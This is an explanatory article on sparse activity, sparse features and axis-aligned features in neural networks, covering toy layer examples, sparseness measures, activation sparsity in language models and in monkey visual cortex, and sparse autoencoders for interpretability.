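# Sparse activity, sparse features and axis-aligned features in neural networks

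## Units, features and directions in one layer of a network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activity, from the list before it. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for, and neuroscientists have long asked the same about populations of nerve cells. Both groups often call a representation "sparse", but they may mean that few of its units are active at any moment, that few of the things it can represent are present in any one input, or that each of those things has its own unit. A network can have one of these properties without the others, and a little linear algebra is enough to distinguish them.

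### One layer as a matrix

Take a layer with m units. A unit is one coordinate of the layer's activity, so the activity is a vector h with m entries. Suppose the layer represents n features, where a feature is a variable such as "the text is in French". Collect the values of the features in a second vector, x, with 0 for a feature that is absent and 1 for one that is fully present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, connect the two vectors with a matrix:

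h = Wx

W has a column for every feature and a row for every unit. Column by column, the equation reads

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

so the column Wᵢ is the vector that feature i adds to the activity when it is present with value 1. This column is the feature's direction. A row of W belongs to a unit and lists how strongly each feature drives it.

Many layers then apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately. The simplest is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. This makes the layer's activity h = ReLU(Wx), and its units are called neurons.

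An experimenter can record h in a trained network, but not x. The feature values and the matrix W are a description of the layer that a researcher proposes and must justify. Elhage and colleagues know x in their experiments only because they generate it.

### Three features, three units

Let the features be "the text is in French", "the text is about chess" and "the sentence is a question", and give the layer these weights:

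| | French | Chess | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Four inputs are enough to see how the layer behaves:

| Features present | x | Wx | ReLU(Wx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Chess | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Question | (0, 0, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |

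Activity is sparse when few entries of h are non-zero, and features are sparse when few entries of x are non-zero. For the chess text, h has two non-zero entries and x has one. When all three features are present, only two units are active, because the chess and question features cancel each other at unit 2.

The remaining count is the number of non-zero entries in each column of W. The French column has one, so French is an axis-aligned feature, meaning that its direction lies along the axis of unit 1. The chess and question columns have two each, so neither feature is axis-aligned. These counts depend only on the weights and are the same for every input. The counts for h and x change from input to input, so any claim about them has to be about typical inputs.

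The ReLU can also remove differences between inputs. A French question gives Wx = (1, −1, 1) and an English question about chess gives (1, 0, 1). After the ReLU both are (1, 0, 1), so later layers process them identically. Zeros in h can therefore come from absent features, from cancellation or from the ReLU, and we can't determine which from the zeros alone.

### What a row tells about a unit

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Its row in the matrix determines which it is. Unit 3 has one non-zero weight, so it is monosemantic. Unit 1 is polysemantic because its value is x₁ + x₂. It fires for French and for chess, so you can't tell from its firing alone which was present. Elhage and colleagues apply the same test to their toy networks, calling a neuron polysemantic if it has more than one non-zero weight.

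A feature having a single unit does not imply that the unit has a single feature, or vice versa, though it is easy to confuse the two when reading rows and columns. French is axis-aligned, but its unit is polysemantic because chess also drives it. The question feature is the only one on unit 3, which makes that unit monosemantic, but the feature is not axis-aligned because it also acts on unit 2.

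Unit 2 is harder to classify. Its value before the ReLU is x₂ − x₃, and after the ReLU it fires only if the text is about chess. An experimenter who looked only at the texts that made it fire might well call it a chess unit, because the negative weight shows up only when it keeps the unit from firing. But if we classify units by counting their nonzero weights, Unit 2 is polysemantic because it has two.

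Neurons in real networks can respond to odd mixtures of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars, and lists several explanations for such neurons. The best known is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Another is noise during training, which can spread a single feature over several neurons. The explanation the paper calls trivial requires neither superposition nor noise. The features may lie at right angles to one another, with enough dimensions for all of them, and still be at an angle to the axes. The toy layer above also has as many units as features, yet two of its three units are polysemantic.

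### When the axes mean something

Asking whether a feature lies along an axis is useful only if the axes are special in some way. The axes of a word embedding, a table that assigns a vector to each word, are not special. Elhage and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which they multiply every word's vector by an invertible matrix M and the weights that come next by M⁻¹. If h is a word's original vector and V is the original weight matrix, the next layer now computes (VM⁻¹)(Mh), which equals Vh. The network behaves exactly as before, though every coordinate of the embedding may have changed.

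Suppose the three-unit layer has no ReLU and we rotate its activity by 45 degrees in the plane of units 1 and 2. The direction for French moves from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71, 0), so it is no longer axis-aligned. The direction for chess moves from (1, 1, 0) to about (0, 1.41, 0), so it becomes axis-aligned, and the chess text now activates one unit instead of two. The rotation does not change x. Sparse activity and axis alignment therefore depend on the choice of axes, but the sparsity of the features does not.

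A ReLU on each unit removes this freedom. For example, if two units have values 1 and −1, the ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then returns (1, −1), including the negative value that the ReLU would have removed without the rotation, so the rotated network computes something different. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions, and it usually comes from a nonlinearity on each unit.

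Elhage and colleagues classify the neurons of convolutional image networks as a privileged basis, along with the neurons in the MLP layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They classify word embeddings and the transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds a contribution, as having no privileged basis. They prefer not to use the word "neuron" for coordinates in such spaces. Researchers can still find meaningful directions there, such as a gender direction from the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", but they have no reason to look for them along the axes.

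A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with units but doesn't guarantee it. In the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, many neurons respond cleanly to a single feature, such as a curve. Elhage and colleagues report that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, even though their MLP layers also have a privileged basis.

### What counts as a feature

"French" and "chess" are convenient examples because nobody doubts that they are features of a text. A general definition is much harder to find. Elhage and colleagues discuss three working definitions:

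- *Any function of the input.* This admits too much. "Cat" and "car" would be features, but so would "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of features.
- *Any property that people can understand.* This leaves out whatever a network has learned that people have no concept for. Their example is a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a system for predicting how proteins fold, might discover and use.
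- *Any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.* They wrote the paper with this definition in mind, while conceding that it is slightly circular and that they are not much attached to it.

In the last definition, the neuron for each feature belongs to an imagined larger network. In the network under study, the same feature may be spread over hundreds of units. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, x is the activity of an idealised large network in which every feature has its own neuron, and h is the activity of the smaller layer that has to store x. A feature in this sense may therefore be axis-aligned in the smaller layer or not.

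Bereska and Gavves prefer to define features without reference to neurons, as the parts of a representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. They keep the large-network definition as an alternative.

### The linear picture is an assumption

The equation h = Wx assumes that each feature contributes a fixed direction and that the contributions add up. Elhage and colleagues call this a hypothesis. It requires only the step from feature values to activity to be linear. A feature itself can be a very complicated function of the input, as "the text is in French" surely is.

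Researchers have reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. Most of what a network computes is linear. A unit that matches its input against a template fires more strongly the closer the match, which produces a direction with a strength. If a feature has a direction, a unit in the next layer can pick it out in a single step, whereas other encodings would generally take more layers to decode.

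Whether a representation is linear also depends on which variables are treated as the features. Bereska and Gavves describe a language model that other researchers trained on the board game Othello. When each square was labelled black or white, it at first seemed that only a nonlinear method could recover the position from the model's activity. Later work instead labelled the squares as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, and a linear method was enough.

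The linear picture is a good working assumption, but some known exceptions can't be resolved this way. Bereska and Gavves regard work by Engels and colleagues as clear proof that some features in language models are not single directions. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in one circle and the months of the year in another, and their interventions indicated that the models use these circles to do arithmetic with dates. A circle could still be written in the form h = Wx by giving it two columns, one for each coordinate of the plane, but neither column would represent anything by itself, so there would be little point in asking whether either is axis-aligned.

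### Where one list does both jobs

People confuse h and x because much of the vocabulary comes from a model in which they are the same.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small edges at particular orientations. They described a patch of an image as a weighted sum of basic patterns:

I = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

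The patterns φᵢ stay fixed once the model has learned them, and the coefficients aᵢ change with the image. For each image the model chooses the coefficients that minimise

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σᵢ)

where S is a penalty such as |x| or log(1 + x²), σᵢ is the typical size of the coefficient, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty favours descriptions in which a few coefficients do most of the work.

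Olshausen and Field interpret the coefficients in two ways. In the network interpretation, aᵢ is the value of an output unit, which depends on input from the image, on the other units and on a term that pushes the unit's own activity towards zero. The penalty therefore favours sparse activity. In the Bayesian interpretation, the coefficients are latent variables, the hidden quantities that make up the image. The same penalty then represents a prior belief that these features are sparse, meaning that most of the coefficients are close to zero in most images.

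Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, move between sparse features and sparse activity within a page. They conjecture that natural images have "sparse structure", a claim about the world, and search for it by penalising activity spread over many coefficients. On artificial images composed from known sparse ingredients, their algorithm recovered the ingredients. On photographs of natural scenes, it learned localised, oriented patterns much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the cortex.

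In the notation of h = Wx, the layer of output units has h = x = a, and W is the identity matrix. Each column of W therefore has a single non-zero entry, and the number of active units equals the number of present features on every input. The patterns φᵢ are also directions, but in the space of pixels. If the pixels were the units instead, the columns of W would be the φᵢ, and most of them would have many non-zero entries.

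Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, consider codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, so the patterns must overlap. Each additional pattern still has its own coefficient, and that coefficient is still a unit.

Neuroscientists still write the model this way. In *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, the vector s is both the units' responses and the weights on the features that reconstruct the stimulus. *Constrained brain volume in an efficient coding model* likewise pairs each neuron's firing rate with one stimulus feature. Matching each unit to one feature is correct for a model built to this design, but it does not carry over to a layer whose units came first and whose features have to be found afterwards. One of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks has 20 features and 5 units, so x and h have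 different lengths.

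## Sparse activity: few units fire

The simplest way to measure sparse activity is to count the non-zero units. If k of a layer's m units are non-zero on an input, the active fraction is k/m. Averaging this fraction over many inputs measures how sparse the layer's activity is. In the three-unit example, the chess text had h = (1, 1, 0), so its active fraction was two thirds.

Some papers report the percentage of non-zero units, so a low number means sparse activity. Others report the percentage of zeros and call it the sparsity, so a high number means sparse activity. By the second measure, a layer with 5% of its units active has 95% sparsity.

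A count treats a unit at 0.01 the same as a unit at 10. Neuroscientists often prefer a measure named after Treves and Rolls, which takes the size of each response into account:

a = (mean rate)² / mean(rate²)

A unit's rate is how strongly it fires, and both means are taken over all the units. Suppose one of ten units fires at 10 and the rest are silent. The mean rate is 1, and its square is also 1. The squared rates are one 100 and nine zeros, so their mean is 10 and a = 1/10 = 0.1. If all ten units fire at 10, the square of the mean and the mean of the squares are both 100, so a = 1.

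Whenever k of m units fire equally and the rest are silent, a comes to k/m, the same as the count. The two measures differ when the other units are weakly active instead of silent:

| Activity of ten units | Active fraction | Treves–Rolls |
|---|---|---|
| One at 10, nine at 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One at 10, nine at 0.1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| One at 10, nine at 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| All ten at 10 | 1 | 1 |

The formula assumes that rates are never negative. Two units at 1 and −1 have a mean of zero, so a = 0 even though both are active. If activity can be negative, researchers have to take absolute values first.

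Many papers also reverse the scale, so that high values mean sparse activity. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* uses 1 − a. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses a version by Vinje and Gallant that also divides by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of units. If one of ten units fires, 1 − a is 0.9, and dividing by 1 − 1/10 gives 1.

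### Few units per input, or few inputs per unit

The units' responses form a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Applying either measure to a row gives population sparseness, which is high when few units respond to that input. Applying it to a column gives lifetime sparseness, which is high when that unit responds to few inputs.

Here are two codes with four units each:

| | Code A | Code B |
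|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Input 2 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Input 3 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| Input 4 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |

Under both codes, every input activates one of the four units, so the two codes have the same population sparseness. In code B, each unit fires on one of the four inputs, and its activity identifies that input. In code A, the first unit fires equally on all four inputs, so its activity carries no information about which input is present. Its Treves–Rolls value is 1, the least sparse value possible. The other three units never fire, so their Treves–Rolls value is 0/0, and anyone averaging over units has to leave them out or assign them a value by convention.

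The two codes differ in how activity is distributed across the units, and averaging the counts removes this difference. The units in code A fire on 100%, 0%, 0% and 0% of the inputs, and the units in code B fire on 25% each, so both codes average 25%. The average over rows always equals the average over columns, because both are the number of active entries divided by the size of the table.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. If all four units fire on input 1 and none fires on the other inputs, each unit is as selective as in code B, but the whole population is active on input 1.

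Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) measured population and lifetime sparseness in several coding schemes modelled on biology. Their three measures of population sparseness, including Treves–Rolls, agreed closely. They measured lifetime sparseness using kurtosis, which is high when a unit's response is usually near its average and occasionally very far from it. In these codes, lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness. Gabor-like filters, which respond to small edges at particular orientations, had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness, which researchers had often assumed was high too.

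Principal components, the patterns that account for as much of the variation between images as possible, had the highest population sparseness. This is probably because the first few components account for most of the variation in natural images, so the same few units would respond strongly to nearly every image, much as in code A.

Lifetime sparseness remains popular partly because an experimenter can measure it one neuron at a time. In a model, both lifetime and population sparseness are easy to measure. *Contrast normalization* calculates both for 256 model units and 1,000 image patches, and *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* applies the same formula to the units and layers of deep networks.

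### When does a unit count as active?

The exact zeros of a ReLU provide a natural rule for counting. Most current language models use smoother functions, usually SiLU or GELU:

SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x

For an input of −2, ReLU gives 0, SiLU gives about −0.24 and GELU about −0.05. Even at −5, SiLU still gives about −0.03.

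Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, report that the average share of zeros can exceed 90% when their language models run with ReLU, whereas SiLU does not produce sparsity. But SiLU gave a lower (better) validation loss in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.122 compared with 2.161 for ReLU.

Most current models also have gated layers, which multiply the output of the activation function by a second signal computed from the same input. *Activation Sparsity with Weight Approximation for Faster LLM Decoding on Offloaded Weights* (2026) notes that these layers produce almost no exact zeros when the activation function is smooth. Nearly 100% of units would therefore count as non-zero, however uneven the activity was.

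One remedy is to change the activation function. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) replaced GELU with ReLU in an image model so they could count zeros, and its accuracy fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%. But this requires training a different network, and the count describes that network rather than the original.

Otherwise a researcher has to choose a cut-off. This could be a fixed threshold. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, for example, counts a unit as active only if it spikes at least four times. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, instead keep just enough of the largest entries for their absolute values to add up to a fraction p of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero.

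The choice of p can greatly change the measured sparsity. For the ten units with one at 10 and nine at 0.1, the values add up to 10.9. With p = 0.9, the large unit alone reaches the target, so the activity is 90% sparse. With p = 0.99, it takes nine units to reach the target, so the same activity is 10% sparse.

Szatkowski and colleagues choose the cut-off by trying a range of values of p and finding the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. They call this the critical sparsity. It lets them compare models with different activation functions, but it measures how much activity they can delete with little loss of accuracy, not how many units are near zero.

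Their results for Gemma3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, illustrate the difference. The critical sparsity was 53% for the output of the activation function and 51% for the vector that enters the layer. They could therefore delete about half the entries of the incoming vector, even though no activation function had pushed those entries towards zero. The axes of that vector may have no special status, so a rotation could change that fraction.

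### Measured levels in language models

Almost all of these measurements come from the MLP layers of transformers, also called feed-forward layers. Li and colleagues trained T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 units in each of these layers, using ReLU and no penalty on activity. About half the units were active at the start, because random weights produce roughly as many positive inputs as negative ones. By the end of training, an average of 2.7% of the units in a layer were active, or about 83 units, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%.

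An average of 2.7% would also fit a layer like code A, with a few units always on and the rest dead. Li and colleagues checked by recording a trained T5-Base on 409,600 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A few units in the first layer fired on about half of the tokens, but around 93.5% of the layer's units fired on less than 10%. None was dead, and 99% fired on more than 1%. The other layers were similar, so T5-Base has a fair degree of lifetime sparseness as well.

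Recent models with ReLU or a similar activation function are still sparse, though less so than T5-Base. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, measured two models that use ReLU², which squares the output of a ReLU and so has the same zeros. In Nemotron-H-8B, 92.73% of the feed-forward activations were zero. This share varied little between batches of text, and the lowest average in 256 batches was 91.76%. In Modded-NanoGPT, a much smaller model, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

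Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a gated 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU. On average, 911 of the 5,632 units in a layer were active. A mild penalty on total activity reduced this to fewer than 30, while average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%.

The number of active units varied widely around the average of 30. Within a layer, the highest count for any token was often more than ten times the mean. Among common tokens, fragments of web links such as "doi" and "nlm" activated the fewest units, and words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among those that activated the most. The first few tokens also activated far more units than later ones, which had earlier text as context.

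| Model | Activation function | Method | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base (Li and colleagues) | ReLU | Non-zero count | 2.7% |
| Nemotron-H-8B (Zhu and colleagues) | ReLU² | Non-zero count | 7.3% |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162M (Zhu and colleagues) | ReLU² | Non-zero count | 18% |
| 1.5B model (Cetin and colleagues) | Gated ReLU | Non-zero count | 16% |
| The same with a penalty (Cetin and colleagues) | Gated ReLU | Non-zero count | Under 0.6% |
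| Gemma3-1B (Szatkowski and colleagues) | Gated, smooth | Kept at critical sparsity | 50% |
| Gemma3-27B (Szatkowski and colleagues) | Gated, smooth | Kept at critical sparsity | 26% |
| Gemma3-27B, instruction-tuned (Szatkowski and colleagues) | Gated, smooth | Kept at critical sparsity | 16% |

The Gemma3 rows are not directly comparable with the others because they measure a different quantity. Deleting small values introduces errors, and the 26% is the share of units that had to be kept for those errors to remain tolerable. The instruction-tuned Gemma3 and the unpenalised 1.5B model therefore both show 16% only by coincidence.

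Larger models in a family tend to be sparser. Li and colleagues found that as T5 gets wider, the percentage of active units falls, although their number rises. Szatkowski and colleagues found a similar but not perfectly regular trend in critical sparsity. Size is not the only influence, since Nemotron-H is much larger than T5-Base but has a higher percentage of active units. The two models also differ in architecture, activation function and training data, so we can't tell from these figures which difference is responsible.

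In a mixture-of-experts model, the measured fraction of active units also depends on which units are counted in the total. Each layer of such a model has many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 out of 128, so if the total includes the units of all the experts, at most 6.25% can be active for any token. Szatkowski and colleagues examine each expert separately and find sparsity comparable to that of ordinary models.

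### Half a percent of neurons in monkey visual cortex

*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) provides a comparison with the brain. The researchers recorded 1,225 neurons in the primary visual cortex of one awake macaque and 982 in another, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron fires. Each monkey saw 2,250 patches of natural scenes three times.

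They counted a neuron as strongly active if its response exceeded half of its highest response to any image. An average image strongly activated 6.0 neurons in the first monkey and 4.1 in the second, or 0.49% and 0.42% of the neurons recorded. They avoided the Treves–Rolls measure because fluorescence is unreliable at low firing rates, and baseline errors affect that measure much more than they affect a half-peak count.

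Tang and colleagues also calculated lifetime sparseness, the share of images that strongly activated an average neuron, which was 0.49% in the first monkey and 0.41% in the second. These averages have to match those for population sparseness, apart from rounding, because both calculations count the same responses, those above half of a neuron's own peak. Tang and colleagues nevertheless present the close match as a finding. The individual cells are better evidence that the neurons are selective, because most responded strongly to only a small number of images. One preferred the curve along the lower rim of a cat's eye, and tests with artificial patterns confirmed the preference.

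The weaker responses also carried information about the images. Using all the activity, a simple classifier correctly identified which of the 2,250 images the first monkey was seeing in 54% of cases, against 0.04% by chance. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, its accuracy was 28%. To come within 1% of its full performance, it needed the strongest 40% of responses for the first monkey and 30% for the second.

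The figures of 0.5% for the cortex and 7.3% for Nemotron-H are not directly comparable, because the half-peak rule used for the cortex excludes many responses that the non-zero count used for Nemotron-H would include. They therefore don't establish that the cortex is about fifteen times sparser. Applying the half-peak rule to a language model would make the comparison fairer, but would still leave out the weaker responses that helped the classifier.

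### What an activity count can tell us

The active fraction shows how much of a layer is in use on a given input, and so how much computation a program might skip. The network then multiplies each unit's value by a column of weights and adds up the results. A unit at exactly zero adds nothing to the sum, so the program can skip its column without changing the result. If the value is small but not zero, skipping the column changes the result slightly.

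Lomeli and colleagues calculate how much computation a gated layer with ReLU can skip. A layer with N units and D inputs normally needs 3ND operations, but it needs only (3 − 2s)ND when a fraction s of the units is zero. At s = 0.9, this removes 60% of the operations. It can't remove more than two thirds, because the program has to compute the ReLU's input for every unit to find out which are zero.

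The time saved is usually smaller, since graphics processors are much better at large, regular multiplications than at picking out scattered columns. Cetin and colleagues wrote special code for the purpose and ran a sparse 2-billion-parameter model 20.5% faster. Zhu and colleagues keep the multiplication as it is and save memory instead, by storing only the non-zero values and their positions during training. This reduced the memory per token by about 30% for Nemotron-H. (In brains, the corresponding saving would be the energy cost of firing.)

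We can't tell from the active fraction what the units respond to. If we randomly shuffle the values of a layer's units separately for each input, each input keeps the same number of active units and the same Treves–Rolls value, but each unit's activity no longer has a consistent relation to the input. Lifetime sparseness has the same limitation. If a unit fires on 1% of inputs and we reassign its responses to a random 1%, its lifetime sparseness stays the same.

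A low fraction of active units is weak evidence that a layer has found sparse structure in its data, because activity can become sparse even when the data is meaningless. Li and colleagues trained their image model on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled images, after replacing every label with a random one. At the end of training, fewer than 10% of the units in each layer were active. Activity also became sparse when they replaced the images with random pixels. They suspect that the training process causes this sparsity, and they show for a simplified network that the first training steps tend to reduce activity.

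How often a unit fires is not enough to determine how many features drive it, even when the data are meaningful and the unit is selective. A unit that fires on 1% of tokens may respond to one feature present in 1% of tokens, or to ten unrelated features, each present in a different 0.1%.

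## Sparse features: few latent variables are present

A feature that occurs in 0.1% of tokens is rare whatever the units of a network do. In their synthetic data, Elhage and colleagues set each feature to zero with probability S and otherwise draw its value evenly from between 0 and 1. S is the feature's sparsity, and 1 − S is the share of inputs on which it is present. If all n features have the same sparsity, an input contains on average

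n(1 − S)

of them.

If a layer represents 100,000 features and each is present on 0.05% of inputs, then 1 − S is 0.0005 and the average input contains 100,000 × 0.0005 = 50 features. If the features occur independently, about 95% of inputs contain between 36 and 64 features.

The average number of features present in an input depends only on how common each feature is, but the spread also depends on which features occur together. Suppose the 100,000 features come in 100 bundles of 1,000, and the features in a bundle always appear together. Each feature is still present on 0.05% of inputs, and the average is still 50. But about 95% of inputs now contain no features, and the rest contain at least 1,000.

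Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers long vectors from a small number of measurements, defines sparsity with a fixed limit instead of a probability. A vector is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses separate symbols for the limit and the probability. The two measures nearly agree when features are independent. In the example, k = 80 would cover more than 99.9% of inputs. With the bundles, any k below 1,000 would fail on about 5% of inputs, even though the probabilities are the same.

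### What can change feature sparsity

The definition of sparse features doesn't involve h or W, so changing the layer's axes can't affect whether the features are sparse, but changing the data or the list of features can. For example, the feature "the text is in French" is present on a small share of web pages but on every page of a French novel. The length of each input also matters, because a whole book is more likely to mention chess than a single token is.

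How sparse the features are depends on which features we list as much as on which inputs we count, so the question only makes sense once we have settled both. If French text is rare in the data, "the text is in French" is a rare feature and "the text is not in French" is a common one, though they carry the same information. Splitting a feature can also change the sparsity. If we replace "dog" with 200 breeds, and every dog in the data belongs to exactly one of them, the number of features present stays the same while the list gets longer, so the fraction present falls.

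Elhage and colleagues argue that most features worth representing are rare. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. They add that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A model with information about many such people has many features that are almost always absent.

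Some latent variables always have a value. Every token has a position in its text, and every object in a photograph has an orientation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that useful concepts in board games, such as a knight fork in chess, may also be common.

Someone who believes that all features are sparse could reply by listing the features differently. Position in a text of 1,000 tokens can be described as one variable that is nearly always non-zero, or as 1,000 features ("this is token 1", "this is token 2" and so on), each present on 0.1% of tokens. Both lists describe the data correctly, but to decide which one describes the network, we have to look at its activity. If the activity moves steadily along one direction as the text goes on, a single column of W describes it and the 1,000 columns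 are unnecessary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a trained network, researchers know h but neither x nor W, so they have to estimate both. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the layer's activity from a large set of directions while using only a few of them at a time. The idea is Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, with a layer's activity in place of an image patch. Training goes like this:

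1. Record the activity h of one layer on many inputs, typically hundreds of millions of tokens.
2. Encode each h as a longer list of numbers, z = σ(E(h − b) + c). The entries of z are the SAE's latents, E is a matrix with a row for each latent, and b and c are vectors of constants. The function σ, often a ReLU, sets many latents to zero.
3. Decode the latents with ĥ = Dz + b. D has a column for each latent, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h.
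4. Compute the loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ. The first term is the squared error, and the second charges for every active latent in proportion to its value.
5. Adjust E, D, b and c slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat with more inputs.

If training succeeds, the columns of D approximate the feature directions in W, and z approximates x. SAE training usually also fixes the length of D's columns, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the latents, without making z any sparser.

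The three-unit layer from the beginning shows why the penalty is necessary. Before the ReLU, the chess text had activity (1, 1, 0). An SAE whose directions lie along the three axes can rebuild this with two latents at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with the chess direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) can rebuild it with one latent at 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The error is zero in both cases, so the loss is lower with the chess direction only because of the penalty.

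An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active per input. In the version above, L0 depends on λ. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input. A BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of k per input across a batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a threshold and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold.

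In a TopK SAE, the researcher sets L0 before training, so it doesn't estimate how many features are present. How often a single latent fires is more informative, because TopK doesn't fix in advance which latents fire often and which fire rarely.

### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Many SAEs have some latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, despite the pressure towards sparsity. Researchers were unsure whether these dense latents were failures of training, and some had added penalties to get rid of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined the latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They sorted those they could explain into six classes:

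| Class | What the latents encode |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text |
| Context-binding | Which of the main ideas of a passage is currently active |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the predicted token; some of them regulate how confident the prediction is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
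| PCA | The direction in which the activity varies most |

The case against sparsity would lead us to expect some dense latents to track position. Sun and colleagues measured the activity along each dense latent's direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. For some latents, it rose or fell with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the beginning of the text. The paragraph latents did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs. The model therefore represents position at least in part as a few variables that are always present, rather than only as many rare ones.

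The alphabet latents are common only in the last layer tested, just before the model produces its output. One of them fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.

The context-binding latents fit less well with the idea that a feature has a fixed meaning. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activity along such directions and used a second language model to classify which of the two ideas the continuation was closer to. The classification was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the second model was given examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions represent whatever the current topic is, but they can't rule out a general meaning that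 nobody has yet described.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a variable that varies above and below its average needs two latents, one for each side. A single variable that is always present can therefore appear in an SAE as two latents that each fire about half the time.

Sun and colleagues tested whether training had produced the dense latents by accident. They removed from the activity all the directions that these latents covered and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, but removing the directions of an equally large set of sparse latents had no such effect. The dense latents therefore come from the activity itself, though each one isn't necessarily a single dense feature. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that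 some are noisy sums of several sparse features.

### An early attempt to measure feature sparsity

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) tried to estimate how many features are present in an activity vector. SAEs were not yet the standard tool, and the paper used ordinary sparse coding, which searches for the best coefficients for each input instead of computing them in one step with an encoder.

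Deng and colleagues divided the sum of the coefficients by the largest one. Counting the non-zero coefficients worked poorly because the search leaves many tiny ones. With coefficients of 5, 5, 0.1 and 0.1, the count is 4 and the ratio is 10.2/5 = 2.04. Their preferred measure, the normalised loss, adds to this ratio a penalty for the part of the activity that the coefficients don't reconstruct.

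In tests on artificial data with a known number of features present, both measures were close to the true number up to about 20 features. Above that they levelled off, so a layer with 50 features present would have looked sparser than it was. Both measures also distinguished three sparse datasets from three that were not sparse.

Deng and colleagues then applied the normalised loss to the word embeddings of small language models from the BERT, TinyStories and GPT families. All the embeddings scored as much sparser than random Gaussian vectors, with losses in the range where the measure had proved reliable. In four small BERT models, the embeddings were the sparsest layer, and sparsity fell with depth before rising again in the last layers.

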